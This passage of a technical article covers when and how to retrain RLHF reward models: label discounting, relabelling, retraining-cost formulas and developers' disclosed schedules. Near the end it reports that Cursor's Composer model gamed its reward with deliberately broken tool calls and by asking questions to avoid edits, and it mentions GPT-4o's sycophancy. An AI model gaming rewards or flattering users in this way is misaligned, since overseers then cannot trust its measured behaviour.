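Their synthetic test had 100 periods with 20 comparisons in each. Preferences stayed fixed for the first third, changed gradually during the second, and stayed fixed again in the last. Discounting and a sliding window both predicted the final preferences much better than equal weighting did. The window worked best at 33 periods, almost the same length of time the final preferences had held, and got worse as it expanded to include older labels. Discount factors from 0.5 to 0.97 all gave more than 80% accuracy. The best argument for discounting is that it works across such a wide range, since a real developer doesn't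 know when preferences last settled.

They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on three modified public datasets:

| Data | Simulated change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions on global issues | Gradual, from US opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones | Equal weighting about 55% accurate, discounting above 60% |
| UltraFeedback | Sudden, from one public reward model's verdicts to another's | Discounting far ahead when the change was recent and reversed most verdicts |
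| HH-RLHF's harmlessness prompts | From a helpfulness score to a safety score, sudden or gradual | Discounting more than 10 points ahead after the gradual change |

When changes were sudden, the advantage reached about 20 points. Adding the date to each prompt so that the model could learn the trend itself made little difference.

These changes were extreme. On UltraFeedback, discounting and equal weighting performed about equally when the switch reversed 70% of verdicts or fewer. Real preferences are unlikely to change that much between retraining rounds, so a uniform discount may often make no visible difference. Son and colleagues also set the discount for the harmlessness data using the date of the change, which they knew because they had created the change themselves. With a change at period 81 of 100, their formula gives a discount of 0.76 and a half-life of 2.5 periods. They used 0.95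 on the other two datasets, but this was also a discount per simulated period, so it is not evidence for 0.95 a month.

### Why the two studies give different advice

Wolf and colleagues found that keeping every label worked best, while Son and colleagues recommend giving labels less weight as they age. Each approach suits the raters in its own simulation. Wolf and colleagues' gold model doesn't change, so old labels are still correct, and they cover answers that a restarted policy will write again. Son and colleagues' simulated raters would reverse many of their old choices, so training on those labels would push the reward model to score the answer people now like less above the one they now prefer.

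Discounting matched equal weighting in Son and colleagues' test with stable preferences, but that doesn't show it is the safer default. The test had 10,000 labels, which were still equivalent to about 3,900 after discounting. The labels were also dated at random, so recent ones covered the same kinds of answer as old ones. In real retraining rounds, each batch of labels covers answers from a different policy, so the newest labels can't replace the oldest.

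Neither study uses naturally occurring preference change. Wolf and colleagues don't simulate any change, and Son and colleagues' raters switch between known sets of preferences on a known schedule. But participants in *Moral Change or Noise?* contradicted themselves within a single session as well as changing between sessions. Discounting older labels treats both kinds of inconsistency as effects of age, even though a careless judgment is no more reliable for being recent.

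### Matching the treatment to the diagnosis

An audit that has people judge reference pairs again can indicate which simulation is closer to the developer's situation. The following rule is an inference from the two studies, and nobody has tested it as a whole:

| What the audit finds | Old comparative labels | Old absolute labels |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts or answers, but the same verdicts on reference pairs | Pool at full weight | Pool at full weight |
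| The same choices, but fewer answers judged acceptable | Pool at full weight | Adjust for the new standard, or replace |
| Changed choices about one habit, such as chatty introductions | Discount or relabel pairs that differ in that habit; pool the rest | Relabel or drop answers with that habit; check the rest against the current standard |
| Changed choices on many kinds of pair | Discount all by age, and relabel the most important | Replace |
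| Raters less consistent, with no lasting change | Pool, and collect several verdicts on each new pair | Pool, and collect several verdicts on each new answer |

If the audit also finds that the developer shouldn't follow the change in preference, the old labels should keep their full weight in whatever score represents the fixed standard.

Pooling old and new labels after a change in preference can produce the wrong ranking even when the new labels are clear. Suppose the cooking assistant's developer has 900 old labels comparing recipes that differ only in having a chatty introduction, and raters chose the chatty one 60% of the time. In 300 new labels, they chose it 40% of the time. Across all 1,200 labels, the chatty version wins 55% of the time, so the reward model still scores it higher. If the old labels are a year old and a label's weight is multiplied by 0.95 each month, that share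 falls only to 52%. Each old label must count for less than a third of a new one before the ranking changes, which would take more than 21 months at that rate.

The size of the change is a better guide than age. Suppose $n_{\text{old}}$ labels concern one kind of pair, and the share of people choosing a given answer has since moved by $\delta$. The weight for each old label that minimises the expected squared error in the estimated current share is

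$$w = \frac{1}{1 + n_{\text{old}}\,\delta^2/v}, \qquad v = p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share choosing that answer, so $v$ is close to 0.25 when opinion is fairly evenly divided. For 900 old labels, this gives:

| Change in the share since the old labels | Best weight for each old label |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.74 |
| 3 points | 0.24 |
| 5 points | 0.10 |
| 20 points | 0.01 |

With only 50 old labels, the best weight for them after a five-point change is 0.67. A small set of old labels can't outweigh the new ones, and it still helps reduce chance error. So a developer should be most willing to discount old labels where they are most plentiful.

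The formula is a rough guide, because a reward model learns from many kinds of pair at once and the developer has only an estimate of $\delta$. With 900 old labels and 300 new ones, the standard error of that estimate is about 3.3 points, so the developer can't distinguish a change of one or two points from no change. Developers who haven't measured the change can fall back on discounting old labels by age.

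In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) provide some evidence for forgetting selectively. Their system learns from ratings in the PRISM dataset to choose which of four chatbot answers to show each user. After the initial training, they reversed the ratings of half the users. On a scale from 0 to 1, systems with a sliding window then averaged ratings of 0.544 to 0.560, barely above the 0.542 from choosing at random. Ordinary updating averaged 0.601. A system that lowered its confidence only where its predictions were surprisingly wrong averaged 0.641, and it did about as well as ordinary updating when no ratings were reversed.

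This evidence is indirect because the system reduces its confidence in some predictions rather than reweighting labels. The experiment also completely reversed the affected users' ratings, whereas the paper's argument is about people who change one taste and keep the others. Still, the experiment shows that forgetting everything equally can be worse than having no deliberate forgetting.

### When relabelling is worth the money

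Relabelling an old pair costs about as much as labelling a new one. If the policy no longer writes answers like the old ones, the money is better spent on labelling its current answers. Relabelling makes most sense for answers the policy still writes, and for rare but important prompts, such as questions about undercooked chicken, that a new random sample might barely include.

The developer can find the labels most in need of replacement by training a small reward model on only the new labels and scoring the old pairs with it. People should judge a pair again if the model's scores strongly contradict its old label. Reversing those labels automatically would take less work, but a model trained on a few new labels will make mistakes on unfamiliar answers. People should also relabel a random sample of the old pairs, since the small model may miss changes that its training data don't cover.

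### Absolute labels need stricter treatment

Discounting by age works poorly for absolute labels, because the standard people apply can rise quickly. In the earlier example of 5,000 labels a month for three years, the weighted average age of the labels is still about 12 months after discounting. If acceptance fell by 13 to 23 points a year, as on Chatbot Arena, a reward model trained on them would overestimate current acceptance by about 13 to 23 points. Keeping the error below 3 points would require a half-life of roughly six to ten weeks, which would effectively discard nearly all the old data.

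A better approach is to model the rising standard directly. In the earlier formula for acceptance, $\sigma(r(x,y) - c)$, the developer can fit a separate standard $c_t$ for each period while keeping one reward function $r$ for all of them. Old labels then still help to show which answers are better, while the newest ones determine how good an answer now has to be to be accepted. The developer needs repeated judgements of the reference pairs to tell a rise in $c_t$ apart from changes in the policy.

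This adjustment assumes that the standard has risen equally for every kind of answer. If acceptance of chatty recipes has fallen by 30 points and acceptance of plain ones by 10, a single $c_t$ will leave the chatty recipes overrated, so people need to judge them again.

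## Choosing a retraining schedule

Retraining a reward model takes labels, computing and testing, and achieves little if the model is still accurate. But if the developer waits too long, training against an inaccurate reward model makes the policy worse. A developer can retrain on fixed dates, after the policy has changed by a set amount, or when a test or audit suggests a problem.

| Rule | Change it suits | What it costs | How it fails |
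|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Preference change and slow prompt shift | A predictable sum, and the team can book raters in advance | Pays for rounds that nobody needed; too slow when a policy exploits the reward model within days |
| Policy movement, in KL divergence or training steps | Output shift | Almost nothing to measure, but training stops while people label | Never triggers while the policy stays fixed, even if preferences change; some movement is harmless |
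| Alarm from a test or audit | Sudden or irregular changes; preference change only if the alarm uses fresh human verdicts | Continual monitoring and audits | False alarms; misses small changes; comes after the damage has begun |

### Setting a limit on policy movement

A movement rule needs a limit, and an experiment by Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* could supply one. They split their labels in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the models. The two models gave the policy similar scores for about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training scored it higher. A developer could run this test once and, in later runs, refit the reward model well before the point where the scores diverged. That limit may still be too high, because the two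 reward models can share errors.

*CharacterFlywheel* describes how Meta set a different limit after a failed release. Version 12 of its chatbot beat the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons scored by the reward model for user traffic, but in only 43.7% of those scored by the reward model for internal conversations. Successful versions had usually won 50% to 65% on the user-traffic model. In the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% and stays below 65%. One failure is weak evidence for the exact limit, but a new policy that wins by an unusually large margin on one reward model and loses on another is a good reason to collect human judgments.

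### A simple cost rule

For a calendar rule, the developer has to choose the interval. Suppose a round costs $C$, and each month of the reward model's age adds $s$ to the monthly loss from its errors. At age $t$ the loss is $st$ a month, so over an interval of $T$ months it adds up to $sT^2/2$. The average monthly cost is

$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{sT}{2}.$$

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, $-C/T^2 + s/2$, equals zero, which gives

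$$T^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{s}}.$$

With $C = 60$ and $s = 10$, in thousands of dollars, the best interval is about 3.5 months and the average cost is 34.6 a month. If $s$ doubles, the interval shortens to about 2.4 months. Inventory managers use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock.

The cost curve is fairly flat near its lowest point. Retraining every two months or every six months would cost 40 a month in this example, about 15% more than the minimum. Doubling or halving the best interval raises the cost by 25%. A rough estimate of $s$ is therefore good enough.

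### Why the cost of age is hard to estimate

The formula requires the loss in money, but an audit measures it in points of accuracy, which have no fixed price. The value of a point also depends on how the reward model is used. Even an old reward model does no harm if nobody is using it to train models or to rank or filter answers.

The age effect is easier to measure. At the end of a round, the developer can score the same freshly labelled pairs with the old and new reward models. Suppose the old model is three months old, the new one is 6 points more accurate, and the team values a point at $5,000 a month. The gap averages 2 points per month of age, so $s$ is 2 times $5,000, or $10,000. With 500 pairs, and models that disagree on a fifth of them, the 6-point gap has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the best interval could be anywhere from 2.7 to 5.9 months. If the team retrained every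 3.5 months, it would overspend by at most about 14% as long as the best interval was in that range.

The rule's assumption of steady decline may be a bigger problem. In *CharacterFlywheel*, nearly all of the September reward model's loss of accuracy on saved conversations had appeared by October's batch, 25 days later. On pairs from annotators' live chats with the characters, the model's accuracy fell from 60.8% on September's batch to 50.3% on October's, no better than guessing, and stayed between 50% and 51.3% until the end of December.

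If the loss jumps to $J$ a month when a new policy appears and then stays level, the square-root formula doesn't apply. Refitting is worthwhile if $J$ times the number of months until the next jump exceeds $C$. With $J = 40$ and a new policy every two months, a refit saves 80 and costs 60. It is best to refit immediately, since delay reduces the saving but not the cost.

### Separate clocks for outputs and preferences

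Output shift can matter within one training run, so retraining to correct for it should be scheduled by KL divergence or training steps. An early example is *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which researchers kept collecting labels on the policy's latest answers during a run of 2 million episodes (an episode is one answer, written and scored). They refitted the reward model 19 times after training began, at evenly spaced label counts, and paused training whenever the labels fell behind schedule. They scheduled three-quarters of the additional labels for the first half of the run. Fresh labels were important for summarisation but not for simpler tasks about writing style, so a KL or step limit that works for one task may be needlessly strict for another. Refitting more often is not always better either, since Ackermann and colleagues got better results with longer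 gaps between refits.

Teams need to check for preference change every few months, even when they aren't training, because Chatbot Arena voters became harsher over a period of months. Having reference pairs judged again every day would mostly measure rater inconsistency. The policy's outputs need more frequent checks during training, since a quarterly check could miss an entire training run.

### What experiments on retraining schedules found

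Research on when to retrain deployed models mostly concerns classifiers. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) weighs the cost of retraining against the drawbacks of keeping an old model. It gives the example of a firm that predicts house prices, mainly for people interested in mansions. If only studio flats change price, a new model is of little use to those customers. Similarly, a change in how people feel about chatty introductions matters little if the policy no longer writes them.

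The CARA method estimates the error from keeping an old model by looking at its mistakes on recent labelled data, giving more weight to cases that resemble current queries. It then subtracts the error the model would have made on those queries under the old data, so that queries which were always difficult don't trigger retraining. An audit must similarly distinguish a reward model that has become worse from response pairs that are closer in quality. One version of CARA retrains when this estimate passes a threshold, another when its running total does, and a third at whatever fixed interval would have worked best on past data.

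The table shows how much more each approach costs than the best schedule in hindsight on three real datasets, averaged over a range of retraining costs. ADWIN and DDM are standard drift detectors that trigger retraining whenever they detect a change.

| Approach | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on estimated cost | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| Best past interval | 64% | 5% | 38% |
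| ADWIN | 286% | 86% | 74% |
| DDM | 157% | 100% | 57% |
| Never retrain | 17% | 141% | 189% |

On the electricity data, never retraining cost far less than following either detector. ADWIN retrained 20 times on average, compared with 2.4 for the best schedule, and raised accuracy only from 71% to 72%. The fixed interval came first in two of the nine tests, six of which were synthetic. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis attribute those two results to regular cycles in the data. One test used a synthetic dataset whose labelling rule reversed every ten batches. The other used flight delay data, where the fixed interval's lead was negligible.

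Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, object that CARA assumes a task of constant difficulty and nearly stable data. Their own method forecasts how accurate the current model and possible future models will be:

1. Record the error of each past model on its own batch of data and on every later batch.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts this error from when the model was trained, when it was tested, the gap between the two, and how much the data shifted.
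3. Use the forecasts, with their uncertainty, to estimate the total cost of retraining now and of waiting.
4. Retrain if the 95th percentile of the total cost is lower that way.

This method had a lower total cost than the interval that had worked best on past data on all seven datasets, by 2% to 19%, and the lowest cost of any method on six. These percentages understate the improvement, because even a perfect schedule leaves some errors. On the electricity data, the method closed about two-thirds of the gap between the fixed schedule's cost and the lowest possible cost. The fixed schedule retrained once whether retraining was cheap or expensive. The forecasting method retrained an average of 2.5 times when it was cheap and 0.1 times when it was expensive, compared with 5.6 and zero for the best schedules. Moderate errors in the assumed cost of retraining made little difference, which fits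 the flat cost curve above.

Regol and colleagues also prove that the best schedule over $T$ periods contains at most $T - \sqrt{C/s}$ rounds, where $s$ is now the most that one period's fresher data can improve the loss. For a year with $C = 60$ and $s = 10$, the limit is nine rounds, far more than the three or four that the cost rule suggests. The bound is more useful for ruling out retraining. With the same $C$ and $s = 0.4$, it falls below zero, so the best schedule for that year includes no retraining.

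These results are good evidence against retraining at every detected shift, but weaker evidence against retraining reward models on a fixed schedule. In the experiments, every batch came with labels at no extra charge, whereas a reward model's developer has to buy labels even to learn whether retraining is worthwhile. The classifiers also didn't affect the data they received next, but a new reward model is used to train a new policy, whose answers then cause the next shift. Forecasting also requires data from past periods. Regol and colleagues used seven periods in their main tests and still did well with fewer, while Meta's four reward models and four batches provide ten error figures. A team in its first year has almost nothing to forecast from, so it is more practical to start with a fixed schedule and audits.

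### What developers have disclosed

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies about once a week. Crowdworkers talked to each new policy, and these conversations produced the labels for the next update. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models to those trained on a fixed dataset.

For *Llama 2*, in 2023, Meta collected preference labels in weekly batches but trained only five successive versions with RLHF, so it did not retrain after every batch. Before each new version, it gathered labels on the latest models' answers. One version lost some ability to write rhyming poems after training only on its immediate predecessor's answers, so Meta went back to including the best answers from all earlier versions. The risk of such regressions in each round should be weighed when deciding how often to retrain. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six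 rounds, each with new preference labels. Meta trained the reward model on all the labels available at the time, but used only the latest batches to train the policy directly on comparisons.

The more recent *CharacterFlywheel*, published in 2026, covers Meta's work up to April 2025. Its reward models date from September, October, November and December 2024, and Meta deployed eight new chatbot versions in the nine months from August 2024, so both schedules were roughly monthly. Each version had a seven-day trial, typically with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the old one. Meta also trained the same starting model on prompts from either the latest version's conversations or earlier versions' conversations. The fresher prompts raised engagement among active users by 10.6%. This comparison isolates the age of the prompts, but it measures engagement, which is not the same as quality.

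Some products now learn from users almost continuously. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reported that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores -0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. The expected reward for a suggestion is therefore positive only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

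In March 2026 the company described a similar process for its coding agent, Composer. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after testing it for regressions. The model learns from the responses of people using the current version, so its outputs have little time to shift before it trains on that feedback.

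Fast updates didn't prevent Composer from exploiting its reward. The developers had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by making a broken call when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The developers noticed the fall in edits through monitoring and changed the reward. Even with fresh feedback, people still have to check how behaviour is rewarded.

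This approach suits a product whose users show within minutes or hours whether an answer was useful. Jackson and colleagues expect slower feedback as agents take on longer tasks. Developers of a medical or legal assistant may wait much longer to learn whether its advice was good. A quick thumbs-up can also reward flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

There is no industry standard for a new team to copy, and little public information on other current schedules. The developers of the largest general-purpose chatbots disclose little about how often they refit reward models, and outsiders can't infer it from frequent product releases because one reward model can serve several releases.

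### A worked plan

Suppose the cooking assistant's team trains one new policy per round. Each round costs $60,000, with 10,000 labels at $4 each and $20,000 for computing and testing. The team estimates $s$ at $10,000. These figures and the thresholds that follow are invented, and a real team would need to use its own. The cost rule gives an interval of 3.5 months. The team chooses three months because quarterly dates are easier to plan around, which raises the average cost by less than 2%.

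The reward model is 74% accurate on current pairs at the start of the quarter.

| When | Check | Trigger | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five times in each training run, at equal steps of KL divergence | 200 pairs of the policy's latest answers | Accuracy below 67% | Pause training and investigate | Training lead |
| Weekly | Prompt topics and answer features, without labels | Overlap with the labelled data below 90% | Buy 200 labels on the affected topic or feature | Data lead |
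| Monthly | 500 current pairs | Accuracy below 71%, and again on a second sample | Start the next round early | Reward model lead |
| Monthly | 500 reference pairs, a third of a set of 1,500 | Over a quarter, accuracy at least 3 points lower with new labels than with the original ones | Decide whether to follow the change | Review panel |
| Every three months | The quarter's audits | The date itself | Start a round, or record why the team is skipping it | Reward model lead |
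| Before each release | Human comparison with the old policy, safety tests and a seven-day trial | Any serious failure | Keep the old policy | A release reviewer outside the training team |

The checks during training use small samples because they are meant to detect large failures. If accuracy is still 74%, each check has about a 1% chance of a false alarm, or 5% over the run. If accuracy has fallen to 64%, each check has about an 80% chance of detecting the drop. When training pauses, raters compare the latest answers with those from the previous checkpoint and judge some of the 200 pairs again. If they still prefer the latest answers and have only become less consistent on close pairs, training can continue. Otherwise, the team labels more of the latest answers and refits.

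The monthly check on current pairs would detect a fall to 69% about 80% of the time. It would also raise about two false alarms every three years, so the team takes a second sample before spending $60,000. The reference pairs need a whole quarter to supply enough verdicts. Each pair comes back only once in that time, so raters are less likely to remember it. Once the team has recorded an audit result, it can add the current pairs to the training data, but it must keep the reference pairs out. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* also added its validation samples to its training data.

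The review panel includes the product lead, a dietitian and the person responsible for safety. It will probably go along with users' preferences on chatty introductions but can keep the warning about undercooked chicken. The training lead shouldn't make these decisions alone mid-run. OpenAI's sycophantic update showed that the release reviewer also needs the power to block a version that scores well.

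Scheduled labelling for these checks costs about $64,000 a year, including $16,000 for the checks during training but excluding the release comparison. Skipping one unnecessary round saves nearly the full $64,000.

At the end of each round, the team scores the same 500 fresh pairs with the old and new reward models and re-estimates $s$. Early estimates may be too high for later rounds, because gains shrank after the third round in the simulations reported in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. If the new model is only 2 points better after three months, $s$ falls to about $3,300 and the best interval lengthens to six months. The team should confirm the smaller gain with a second comparison before changing the schedule, and keep the monthly audits either way.
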